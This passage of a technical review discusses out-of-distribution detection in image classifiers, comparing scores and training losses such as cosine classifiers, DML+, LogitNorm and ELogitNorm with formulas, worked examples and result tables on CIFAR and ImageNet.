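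To see what these losses do to the features, they used two measures. *Within-class feature convergence* (WFC) compares the spread inside classes with the spread between them:

$$\text{WFC} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{trace}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right).$$

$\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages themselves, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which works even when a matrix has no ordinary inverse. *Class-mean feature convergence* (CFC) measures how far the class averages $\mu_k$ are from the class weights:

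$$\text{CFC} = \sum_k \left\lVert \frac{\mu_k}{\lVert H\rVert_F} - \frac{w_k}{\lVert W\rVert_F} \right\rVert.$$

$H$ is the feature matrix, $W$ is the weight matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A lower WFC means tighter classes, and a lower CFC means better alignment. The table shows both measures beside the AUROC (in percent) on CIFAR-100. For the cosine classifiers, MaxLogit puts the feature length back into the logit.

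| Classifier | Loss | WFC | CFC | MaxNorm | MaxCosine | MaxLogit | DML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross-entropy | 3778 | 0.79 | 56.93 | 81.78 | 80.96 | 82.34 |
| Ordinary | Focal | 4115 | 0.75 | 43.85 | 81.52 | 80.18 | 83.14 |
| Ordinary | Center | 2106 | 0.69 | 64.88 | 78.96 | 78.98 | 80.34 |
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 396 | 0.62 | 76.39 | 84.14 | 82.53 | 85.34 |
| Cosine | Focal | 554 | 0.47 | 69.85 | 90.90 | 83.41 | 89.38 |
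| Cosine | Center | 251 | 1.17 | 89.85 | 77.40 | 89.62 | 89.86 |

A lower WFC goes with a better MaxNorm in all six networks. A lower CFC goes with a better MaxCosine only in the three cosine classifiers. The relationship reverses in the ordinary classifiers, where the network with the lowest CFC has the worst MaxCosine.

The last two rows also show that including length doesn't always hurt MaxLogit. MaxLogit does 7.5 points worse than MaxCosine with a cosine classifier and focal loss, but 12 points better with center loss.

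Center loss is a poor choice for scores that ignore length. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) scaled feature vectors to length 1 before computing a Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Adding center loss improved classification accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This is one small study, but center loss also lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC for Zhang and Xiang's cosine classifiers, from 88.4% to 83.2%.

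### DML+ and its second network

Since focal loss favors the cosine and center loss favors the length, Zhang and Xiang train one cosine classifier with each loss. Their *DML+* score adds the MaxCosine of the focal-loss network to the MaxNorm of the center-loss network, after scaling both as before. They fix $\lambda$ at 1, so there is no weight to tune. However, using two networks doubles the training compute and memory, and every image has to pass through both.

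The table gives their ImageNet results for ResNet-50s, averaged over four collections of unfamiliar images.

| Score | Training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | Ordinary | 86.60 | 61.16 |
| DML | Ordinary | 87.28 | 54.74 |
| MaxCosine | Cosine classifier, focal loss | 91.10 | 43.33 |
| MaxNorm | Cosine classifier, center loss | 92.35 | 30.46 |
| DML+ | Both cosine classifiers | 93.16 | 29.79 |

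The center-loss network alone provides almost all of the gain. Its MaxNorm beats DML+ in AUROC on three of the four collections. On the fourth, Textures, adding the second network raises the AUROC from 85.21% to 89.70%. The center-loss network also classifies ImageNet slightly better than the ordinary network (72.54% against 72.18%), and Zhang and Xiang recommend it when resources are limited. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, DML+ (87.88%) does worse than the focal-loss network's MaxCosine alone (89.06%).

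Using two networks would help somewhat however they were trained, so Zhang and Xiang also averaged the logits of two ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. This raised the MaxLogit AUROC from about 89% to 91.6%, while DML+ reached 97.1%. Most of DML+'s improvement therefore comes from something other than using two networks, probably the cosine training.

The gains don't extend to every kind of near-OOD image. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, DML+ raised the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from MaxLogit's 76.0% to 88.3%. On CIFAR-10 images, it scored 76.7%, slightly below MaxLogit's 76.9% on the ordinary network.

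### Where length helps an ordinary classifier

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed the lengths and biases from trained networks and kept only the cosines. On CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC of a WideResNet-40-2 from 77.4% to 79.8%, in line with Zhang and Xiang's claim, but lowered that of a DenseNet from 80.3% to 75.0%. Measuring the angle to the class average instead of the class weights had a much larger effect, raising the AUROC to 87.0% for the WideResNet and 89.1% for the DenseNet. A cosine score may therefore perform poorly because its reference direction was poorly chosen.

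Liu and Qin tested the opposite change. They started with a score based on direction and weight length, then added a small multiple of the L1 feature norm, tuning the multiple on Gaussian noise as well. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

| Network | Trained on | Without feature length | With feature length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.4 | 88.6 |
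| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| Swin v2 | ImageNet | 78.9 | 81.0 |

Adding length does not help on CIFAR-10, but it adds four points on the ImageNet ResNet-50, even though length alone is a weaker score there. The choice of norm matters. Adding the L2 norm, the one that appears in the logit, brought the ResNet-50 only to 85.8%. The L1 norm also depends on how the activation is spread over the features. For example, the vectors (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have an L2 norm of 5, but their L1 norms are 5 and 7.

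*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) reports measurements that suggest why direction can be enough on CIFAR-10. In a ResNet-18, the features of near-OOD images were 16% shorter than those of training images, measured from the overall average, and their cosine with the nearest class average was 25% lower. For far-OOD images, length was 24% lower and cosine 27% lower. Both length and direction help distinguish OOD images, but direction changes more, especially for near-OOD images. The comparison probably exaggerates both drops, since new in-distribution images also usually fit less well than training images.

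### Do the gains carry over to transformers?

Liu and Qin found that adding length gained two points on Swin v2 but less than half a point on ViT-B/16, where layer normalization leaves little variation in length. The training recipe also affects feature length. Müller and Hein found that its distribution differed among four ViT-B/16 models with identical architectures.

Abrahao had the same problem with GEODE, a training method that acts on length. It shuffles feature values between images to make artificial outliers, then trains the network to shorten them, less strongly if they point towards a class average. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the near-OOD AUROC of logsumexp from 87.6% to 92.3%. It did not improve a ViT-B/16, which Abrahao attributes partly to layer normalization and partly to the small training set. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it made a ResNet-18 slightly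 worse.

In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) avoid the problem by splitting the feature vector differently. One part lies along the predicted class's weight vector, and its length is the logit (without the bias) divided by the length of that weight vector. The remainder is perpendicular to the weight vector and has no effect on the predicted class's logit. For familiar images, the remainder tends to point the same way as the average remainder for their class. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in both convolutional networks and transformers.

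Their score adds the logsumexp to the cosine between an image's remainder and that class average. They first standardize both terms using the mean and standard deviation on training images, then weight them equally, so the score needs no tuning on noise. Its AUROC averaged 84.9% over three convolutional networks and two transformers, against 81.0% for MaxLogit. They argue that the two parts fail almost independently because they are perpendicular, but perpendicular vectors can still vary together, and the two signals partly do, with a measured correlation of 0.30 to 0.40.

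None of these studies tests DML itself on a transformer, and even networks with the same architecture can behave very differently. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and no score was consistently best. Mixup and similar recipes again made the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one network may therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture and training images.

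## Training with logits of fixed length

A cosine classifier removes length from the training loss by changing the network's last layer. *Logit normalization* (LogitNorm), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes only the loss. During training it divides each logit vector by its length, so making the vector longer can't lower the loss. After training, the system scores inputs with the undivided logits, whose length separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs much better than it does after ordinary training.

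### Why ordinary training lengthens logits

A logit vector is its length $s$ times a vector $u$ of length 1 that gives its direction. If the direction stays fixed, the cross-entropy loss changes with length at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = -\sum_{k \neq y} p_k\,(u_y - u_k).$$

When the correct class $y$ has the largest logit, none of the terms in the sum is negative, so lengthening the vector lowers the loss. For the earlier logits (4, 0, −2, −2), the loss is 0.023 if the first class is correct, and doubling the logits cuts it to 0.00035 without changing the predicted class. If the second class is correct, doubling raises the loss from 4.02 to 8.00. Late in training, the network classifies nearly all examples correctly, so longer vectors lower the loss on nearly all of them.

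Once an example is classified correctly, scaling up its logits keeps lowering the loss, but by less and less. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can get every training example right and there is no weight decay, no finite weights minimize the loss. The weights grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, while the loss falls in proportion to one over that number. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only doubles the weights. *Theory IIIb* (2018) extends the argument to deep networks with many classes. In practice, training stops after a finite number of steps, and weight decay limits how large the weights get. *Feature Incay for Representation Regularization* (2017) also points out that the gradient on the features approaches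 zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

Training doesn't use unfamiliar images, but they pass through the same weights. Wei and colleagues tracked a WideResNet-40-2 during training on CIFAR-10 and found that the logits grew longer for both CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers. In the trained network, the average length was 12.80 for CIFAR-10 and 10.91 for SVHN. At these lengths, the difference has almost no effect on the MSP. With ten classes, a vector that points as directly as possible at one class has an MSP of 0.99991 at length 10.91 and 0.99999 at length 12.80.

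### The loss, step by step

For a training image with logits $z$ and correct class $y$, the calculation has four steps.

1. Compute the length $\lVert z \rVert$ of the logit vector.
2. Divide every logit by this length (plus a tiny number such as $10^{-7}$, to avoid dividing by zero).
3. Divide the result by a temperature $\tau$, which gives every vector the length $1/\tau$.
4. Apply softmax and take the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability.

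In one formula,

$$L(z, y) = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}.$$

The logits (4, 0, −2, −2) have length 4.90, and dividing them by that length gives (0.82, 0, −0.41, −0.41). The logits (8, 0, −4, −4) give the same result when divided by their own length, so the loss is the same for both.

More generally, $L(cz, y) = L(z, y)$ for every positive number $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

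$$\nabla L \cdot z = 0,$$

so the gradient is perpendicular to the logit vector. Written out, it is

$$\nabla L = \frac{1}{\tau \lVert z \rVert}\,(I - uu^\top)(p - e_y),$$

where $p$ holds the probabilities from the fourth step and $e_y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The matrix $I - uu^\top$ removes whatever part of $p - e_y$ lies along $z$. The factor in front makes the gradient smaller for longer vectors. *Heated-Up Softmax Embedding* (2018) describes both properties for networks that normalize their features.

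The LogitNorm loss also depends on the mean of the logits, which ordinary cross-entropy ignores. Adding a constant to every logit leaves softmax unchanged, but it changes the length of the logit vector and therefore the LogitNorm loss. A nonzero mean takes up part of the fixed length without separating any classes, so on correctly classified images the gradient pushes the mean towards zero. LogitNorm leaves the length of the logit vector before normalization undetermined.

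### Why the temperature has to be small

Vectors of fixed length can't bring the loss down to zero. Wei and colleagues prove that for $K$ classes it is at least

$$\log\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-2/\tau}\right),$$

which is 0.797 for ten classes at a temperature of 1. This bound is correct but loose. To reach it, the correct class would need a logit of 1 and the other nine a logit of −1 each, and that vector has a length of about 3.16 instead of 1.

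To find the true minimum, fix the gap between the correct logit and the mean of the others. The loss is then lowest when the others are all equal. A vector of length $1/\tau$ allows a gap of at most $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau$, which it reaches when the logits sum to zero. The lowest attainable loss is therefore

$$L_{\min} = \log\left(1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau}\right).$$

For ten classes, the square root is 1.054.

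| Temperature | Published bound | True minimum | Highest probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.797 | 1.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.739 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00024 | 0.9998 |
| 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost 1 |

At a temperature of 1, the network can't give the correct class a probability above 24%, even for a photograph it recognizes perfectly. Giving every class the same probability has a loss of 2.30, and perfect training would reduce it only to 1.42. Wei and colleagues argue that such a high minimum loss makes the network hard to train, and they found in tests that large temperatures work worse. *Deep Hyperspherical Learning* (2017) describes the same problem for features of length 1, and one of its remedies is to make them much longer. A temperature of 0.04 similarly gives the logits a length of 25.

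The minimum possible loss can't be used to choose the best small temperature, because with ten classes it is below 10⁻⁸ across the whole range Wei's group searched, from 0.001 to 0.05. They instead chose by testing on Gaussian noise, which led them to use 0.04 for CIFAR-10. Each value tried requires training another network, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

A length of 25 is about twice the 12.80 that ordinary training reached, so during training a LogitNorm network can be as confident as an ordinary one. Its lower confidence on new inputs comes from how the system computes the score after training.

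### Scoring with the raw logits

After training, the system skips steps 2 and 3 and computes the MSP or the maximum logit from the raw logits. This does not change the predicted class. Cattelan and Silva's normalization instead discards the length of the logit vector only when scoring.

The LogitNorm network's raw logits are short, with an average length of 1.48 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.49 for SVHN house numbers. The ratio is about 3, compared with 1.2 after ordinary training. The lengths in the table below are the measured averages, while the scores are calculated as if every vector pointed as directly as possible at one class, so that only length differs.

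| Training | Images | Length | MaxLogit | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 12.80 | 12.14 | 0.99999 |
| Ordinary | SVHN | 10.91 | 10.35 | 0.99991 |
| LogitNorm | CIFAR-10 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 0.35 |
| LogitNorm | SVHN | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

MaxLogit differs clearly between the two kinds of image in both networks, but the MSP does so only in the LogitNorm network. In the ordinary network, the logsumexp falls along with the maximum logit and cancels almost all of the difference. In the LogitNorm network, the logsumexp barely changes (2.47 against 2.32), so about five sixths of the difference remains.

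The two images that had an MSP of 1.0 after ordinary training have MSPs of 0.66 and 0.14 after LogitNorm. An MSP of 0.66 is unusually high for a familiar image in this network because it requires a logit vector with a length of at least 2.7, nearly twice the average.

### How length can matter when training ignored it

The length of the logit vector can be informative even after training with a loss that ignores it, because such a loss doesn't hold length constant. Length can change as a side effect while training adjusts the vector's direction. This doesn't explain why familiar inputs end up with longer vectors.

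A ResNet-18 trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm still produced longer logit vectors for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, measured average lengths of 1.98 and 0.80, compared with 10.25 and 8.22 after ordinary training. Their own method normalizes the feature vector instead of the logits during training, and skips the normalization when scoring. When they kept it on for scoring, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar rose from 19.7% to 48.66%, not far below the 53.4% of ordinary training. Most of their method's gain in that network therefore came from length. The same is probably true of LogitNorm, although this test didn't cover it.

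Vector length also helps identify mistakes in networks trained with related losses. Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, used feature length to tell correct predictions from mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 66% for an ordinary classifier and 84% for a cosine classifier, whose loss ignores length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) reports that networks trained on cosine distance produce shorter output vectors for both mistakes and unfamiliar images.

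The explanations are still conjectures. One is that the gradient is perpendicular to the vector, as in cosine classifiers, so each step makes the vector longer, and the vectors that training moves most often should grow most. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks that learn from unlabeled images with cosine losses. In the paper's simulations, inputs from common classes ended up with longer vectors than inputs from rare ones. In real networks trained on CIFAR-10, the vectors were longest for the training images, slightly shorter for the test images and much shorter for CIFAR-100 images.

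Draganov and colleagues' proof that each step lengthens a vector assumes the vector can change independently. In a network, all the vectors depend on the same weights, and they saw vectors shrink in some runs even without weight decay. They list a formal link between length and dissimilarity from the training data as an open question. LogitNorm also leaves the logits of familiar images far shorter than ordinary training does, so steady growth can't be the full explanation. Perhaps weight decay shrinks all the vectors, while training partly restores those of familiar images.

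Regmi and colleagues suggest instead that the network learns to give familiar images features of about the right length, and that unfamiliar images produce shorter feature vectors because they don't activate the learned features. This is close to Dietterich and Guyer's Familiarity Hypothesis. Scott and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous image is pulled towards several classes at once and the pulls cancel, which fits hard training images better than objects that never appeared in training. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that normalizing the features frees their length from constraints that cross-entropy would impose, so the length can carry more information.

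Wei and colleagues analyze why cross-entropy lengthens logits, but they leave a theory of why LogitNorm improves detection to future work.

### Short logits are not enough

A simpler remedy would be to add a penalty on length to the ordinary loss:

$$L = -\log p_y + \lambda \lVert z \rVert.$$

Wei's group tried this on CIFAR-10 with $\lambda = 0.05$. The logits became nearly as short as with LogitNorm, but their average length was 1.90 for familiar images and 1.74 for SVHN, so the two were harder to tell apart than after ordinary training. Across six datasets of unfamiliar images, the average AUROC of the MSP fell from 91.55% to 73.27%. With a larger $\lambda$, training sometimes failed.

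Shrinking every logit vector by the same factor doesn't change how MaxLogit ranks images, so the ranking depends on the ratio between the logit lengths of familiar and unfamiliar images. Because the penalty acts only on training images, it may keep the logits of familiar images small without lowering those of unfamiliar images any further, much as label smoothing does.

### The 2022 results

The main experiments used a WideResNet-40-2 with the MSP as the score, and the results for each loss are averages over five training runs. The table gives the FPR95, which here is the percentage of unfamiliar images accepted.

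| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 64.13 | 28.64 | 84.11 | 70.67 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.33 | 8.03 | 79.09 | 45.98 |
| LSUN, cropped (scenes) | 33.34 | 2.37 | 67.94 | 13.93 |
| LSUN, resized (scenes) | 42.52 | 10.93 | 82.21 | 68.68 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 46.56 | 12.28 | 84.50 | 71.47 |
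| Places365 (scenes) | 60.23 | 31.64 | 81.09 | 80.20 |
| Average | 49.52 | 15.65 | 79.82 | 58.49 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the improvement is large on every test set, and a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet showed similar gains. With CIFAR-100, the improvement is uneven. SVHN and the cropped LSUN scenes account for about two thirds of the average gain, while the result on Places365 barely changes. A system trained on CIFAR-100 would still accept four out of five Places365 scenes as in-distribution.

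Regmi and colleagues got similar results with nine collections, including some closer to the training classes. LogitNorm lowered the MSP's average FPR95 across three networks from 51.9% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.4% to 67.6% on CIFAR-100. All these tests used small images. On ImageNet, Ding and colleagues later found that LogitNorm helped with far-OOD images but not near-OOD ones, and that it concentrates the features in fewer directions.

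LogitNorm lowers accuracy slightly. Wei and colleagues report 94.69% with LogitNorm and 94.75% without it on CIFAR-10, and 75.12% and 75.23% on CIFAR-100. When Regmi's group repeated the comparison, accuracy fell by 0.01 to 1.2 points on all six combinations of network and dataset.

The raw probabilities, however, are poor estimates of how likely a prediction is to be right. The usual measure of this mismatch is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 3.20% to 66.95%, because the network is right about 95% of the time but its average MSP is only about 0.28.

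Temperature scaling corrects this. With a temperature tuned on held-out familiar images, the error was 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for ordinary training. This correction need not make the rejection score worse. In the idealized example above, dividing the raw logits by 0.3 raises the familiar MSP from 0.35 to 0.95 but the unfamiliar MSP only from 0.16 to 0.38.

### Which score to use afterwards

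Anyone who already uses a logit score benefits less than the drop from 49.52% to 15.65% suggests, because the ordinary network with logsumexp accepts only 26.8% of unfamiliar images. The next table compares four scores by average FPR95. ODIN computes the MSP at a temperature of 1,000 after slightly altering the image, and GradNorm uses the size of gradients inside the network.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
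|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 49.5 | 15.7 | 79.8 | 58.5 |
| ODIN | 40.3 | 13.0 | 70.7 | 58.1 |
| Logsumexp | 26.8 | 19.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 |
| GradNorm | 59.0 | 17.8 | 87.0 | 61.9 |

When each network is evaluated with its best score, LogitNorm lowers the FPR95 by about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100 networks tested on Places365, LogitNorm does not improve on the ordinary network's logsumexp score, which has an FPR95 of 79.7%.

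The comparison doesn't include MaxLogit, but two of the scores come close to it. For the LogitNorm networks, Wei and colleagues computed the logsumexp at a low temperature $T$, as $T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$. This exceeds the maximum logit by at most $T \log K$, which is 0.23 for their CIFAR-10 setting and 0.05 for CIFAR-100. ODIN uses a very high temperature, so it ranks images almost exactly by the maximum logit minus the mean logit. ODIN and the plain MSP, neither of which changes when the same constant is added to every logit, do better than the logsumexp on both datasets. Subtracting the mean logit therefore seems to help after LogitNorm training, although ODIN's changes to the image may explain part of its lead.

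The logsumexp at its usual temperature of 1 is a poor choice for these networks. When Regmi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, training with LogitNorm raised its average FPR95 from 34.5% to 55.3%. The logit vectors are so short that the logsumexp differs by only about 0.15 between the typical familiar and unfamiliar vectors in the example above, and a small shift in the mean logit is enough to hide that difference.

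## What logit normalization damages, and the losses that repair it

LogitNorm improved detection on every test collection for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it helped detect some unfamiliar images and made others harder to detect. Using a ResNet-50, Ding and colleagues compare LogitNorm with ordinary training and with their own loss, Extended Logit Normalization (ELogitNorm). The table gives AUROC in percent, with MSP as the score.

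| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | LogitNorm | ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 72.09 | 67.50 | 70.52 |
| NINCO | 79.95 | 81.73 | 83.24 |
| Near-OOD average | 76.02 | 74.62 | 76.88 |
| iNaturalist | 88.41 | 94.57 | 96.15 |
| Textures | 82.43 | 89.30 | 91.46 |
| OpenImage-O | 84.86 | 90.75 | 91.97 |
| Far-OOD average | 85.23 | 91.54 | 93.19 |

LogitNorm's drop in near-OOD performance comes entirely from SSB-hard, whose 980 classes closely resemble those of ImageNet-1K. On NINCO, the other near-OOD collection, LogitNorm gains almost two points. ELogitNorm has a better near-OOD average than ordinary training only because its gain on NINCO outweighs its drop on SSB-hard.

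LogitNorm's six-point gain on far-OOD images also shrinks to two points when the baseline is MaxLogit on the ordinary network in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On near-OOD images, LogitNorm scores two points lower than that baseline.

These ImageNet-1K networks were fine-tuned from ordinary trained weights for only 30 epochs at a low learning rate, so full training might give a different result. But Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-18s trained from scratch. LogitNorm lowered near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 78.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.3% to 82.7% on the 200-class subset of ImageNet, while far-OOD detection improved by three or four points. The exception was CIFAR-10, where near-OOD AUROC rose from 88.0% to 92.3%.

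### Why near-OOD detection might get worse

Ding and colleagues go too far in calling this an unresolved problem for all methods that change training. Of the seven such methods that Zhang and colleagues tested on ImageNet-1K, two slightly beat ordinary training with MSP on near-OOD images and five did worse.

LogitNorm may do damage because shorter logits change what the MSP measures. When logits are long, the MSP depends mostly on how far the highest logit exceeds the second-highest, so a new dog breed that raises the logits of two known breeds gets a low MSP. When logits are short, the length of the vector matters more, and the new breed's vector may be long.

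Suppose an ordinary network gives the logits (8, 7, −7, −8) to a dog of a new breed and (4.8, 0, −2.4, −2.4) to a small but clear dog of a familiar breed. The MSPs are 0.73 and 0.99, so the familiar breed correctly scores higher. Dividing all the logits by 8, which is roughly how much LogitNorm shortened them on CIFAR-10, changes the MSPs to 0.46 and 0.42, so the new breed now scores higher.

This can't be the full explanation, because MaxLogit also doesn't depend on how close the second-largest logit is, but it does slightly better than MSP on near-OOD images for the ordinary ImageNet-1K network. The features have probably changed too. A quick test is to divide the LogitNorm network's raw logits by a temperature well below 1 before computing the MSP. If near-OOD detection recovers, short logit vectors were at least part of the problem.

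### Feature collapse

Ding and colleagues attribute LogitNorm's weaknesses to *feature collapse*, a term they use for two different things. One is *dimensional collapse*, where the features vary along only a few directions. The researchers trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and computed the singular values of the features' covariance matrix, which measure how much the features vary along each direction. Several of these values were close to zero with LogitNorm, while ELogitNorm spread the variance more evenly.

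In *origin collapse*, the features of unfamiliar images cluster near the origin. In a network trained with only two features to show this directly, the features of SVHN house numbers gathered there. Ordinary training also produces origin collapse, and LogitNorm is argued to encourage it.

Length and max-logit scores rely on unfamiliar images having short vectors, so origin collapse is not obviously damage. It is a problem for scores designed to find unfamiliar images elsewhere, such as near the boundaries between classes.

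Dimensional collapse is more clearly harmful. Suppose familiar images differ from their class average by about 0.5, and an unfamiliar image differs from it by 2 in a direction that doesn't help separate the classes. If training shrinks that direction twentyfold, the unfamiliar image is only 0.1 away and looks like a typical member of the class. The Mahalanobis distance can magnify a direction with little variance, but people usually add a constant to the covariance matrix to keep the calculation stable, which limits the magnification.

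In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) study this problem in ordinary networks trained on one kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. All the training images share the same general look, so representing it doesn't help the network lower its loss. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove that distance scores, MSP and logsumexp all fail if the features of familiar and unfamiliar images vary little outside the directions that separate the classes and look alike within those directions.

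Their measure of collapse is easy to compute. Take the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix on familiar images, divide them by their sum to get shares $s_i$, and calculate the *effective rank*,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i\Big).$$

Variance spread evenly over nine directions gives an effective rank of 9. If one direction holds half the variance and the other eight share the rest evenly, the effective rank drops to 5.7. The *participation ratio*, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, gives more weight to the directions with the most variance, so it drops further, from 9 to 3.6.

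In six of the eight image collections that Yang and colleagues examined, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, although the network had 2,048 features. They then took the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, removed the part that separates the classes, and trained networks to reproduce some of what remained. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 comparisons. On ResNet-50, the average far-OOD FPR95 of three scores that use feature distances or residuals fell by 11 to 13 points.

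More varied features alone don't solve the near-OOD problem, however. DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains but 81.2% on new classes from the same domain.

Dimensional collapse in a LogitNorm network can be detected by comparing its effective rank with that of an ordinary network of the same design, using several thousand familiar images that the LogitNorm network didn't train on. A low rank alone is weak evidence, because ordinary training on ten classes also pushes the features towards nine directions. The effective rank doesn't change when all features shrink equally, so detecting origin collapse requires a separate comparison of the feature lengths of familiar and unfamiliar images. If the LogitNorm network has a lower rank than the ordinary one, distance scores need testing before use.

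### Extended Logit Normalization

ELogitNorm divides the logits by a distance instead of their length. The boundary between two classes consists of all feature vectors for which their logits are equal. If $m$ is the predicted class, the average distance from the feature vector $h$ to the boundaries with the other $K-1$ classes is

$$D(h) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq m}\frac{z_m - z_i}{\lVert w_m - w_i\rVert},$$

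and the loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{z_y/D(h)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/D(h)}}.$$

In this made-up example, the network has two features and three classes, with no class biases. The weight vectors are (3, 0) for "dog", (0, 4) for "cat" and (0, 0) for "car", so "dog" is 5 away from "cat" and 3 from "car".

| Features | Logits | Distance to cat boundary | Distance to car boundary | $D$ | Probability of dog |
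|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (15, 0, 0) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.96 |
| (10, 0) | (30, 0, 0) | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0.96 |
| (4, 3) | (12, 12, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

Doubling the features doubles $D$ and leaves the loss unchanged, so with ELogitNorm, as with LogitNorm, training cannot lower the loss just by lengthening vectors. ELogitNorm has no temperature to tune because the distances between the weight vectors set the scale of the normalized logits. If all pairs of weight vectors are a distance $d$ apart, the top normalized logit always leads the others by $d$ on average.

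Ding and colleagues' published code averages over all $K$ classes, including the predicted one, whose distance is zero. This makes $D$ smaller than the formula gives, by 10% with ten classes and 0.1% with a thousand. The extra computation is negligible because the distances between weight vectors need to be calculated only once per batch.

The theoretical argument for ELogitNorm is weak. It relies on the claim that LogitNorm's scaling factor is zero only at the origin, so LogitNorm draws the features there, whereas $D$ is zero wherever all the logits are equal. With 512 features and ten classes, the set where the logits are equal has 503 dimensions. But LogitNorm divides by the length of the *logit* vector, which is zero wherever all ten logits are zero. If the ten weight vectors are linearly independent, that set has 502 dimensions. One extra dimension can hardly explain the difference between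 the two losses.

Neither loss rewards moving towards these sets, since shrinking a vector without turning it leaves the loss the same, apart from the effect of biases. The case for ELogitNorm therefore rests on its results. The next table shows how AUROC changes when ResNet-18s are trained with ELogitNorm instead of ordinary training. SCALE multiplies the features by a factor that depends on how they are distributed, then computes a logit score.

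| Training data | Unfamiliar images | MSP | Nearest neighbors | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 → 92.9 | 90.6 → 92.6 | 82.6 → 92.4 |
| | Far | 90.7 → 96.7 | 93.0 → 96.6 | 86.5 → 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 → 79.7 | 80.2 → 80.1 | 81.0 → 78.9 |
| | Far | 77.8 → 84.5 | 82.4 → 82.8 | 81.4 → 84.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3 → 83.1 | 81.6 → 82.7 | 84.8 → 80.8 |
| | Far | 90.1 → 93.6 | 93.2 → 96.1 | 94.0 → 95.2 |

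In Ding and colleagues' own results, ELogitNorm made near-OOD detection worse for all six scores on CIFAR-100 and for four of the six on ImageNet-200, although they say it improves every score they tested on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. The six scores don't include MaxLogit.

With enough training, ELogitNorm largely avoids LogitNorm's loss of accuracy. After 200 passes through the training data, it classified 77.4% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.5% for ordinary training and 76.1% for LogitNorm. On ImageNet-200 it was the most accurate of the three, at 87.1%. After only 100 passes, it was about 0.6 percentage points behind ordinary training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

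Its probabilities are well calibrated only after dividing the logits by $D$. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error is 1.8% with the divided logits and 26.7% with the raw logits, compared with 3.3% for ordinary training. A system would need the raw logits to reject inputs and the divided ones to report probabilities. With plain temperature scaling, Wei and colleagues got errors below 1% for both ordinary training and LogitNorm, so calibration isn't a strong reason to switch.

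### Normalizing the features instead

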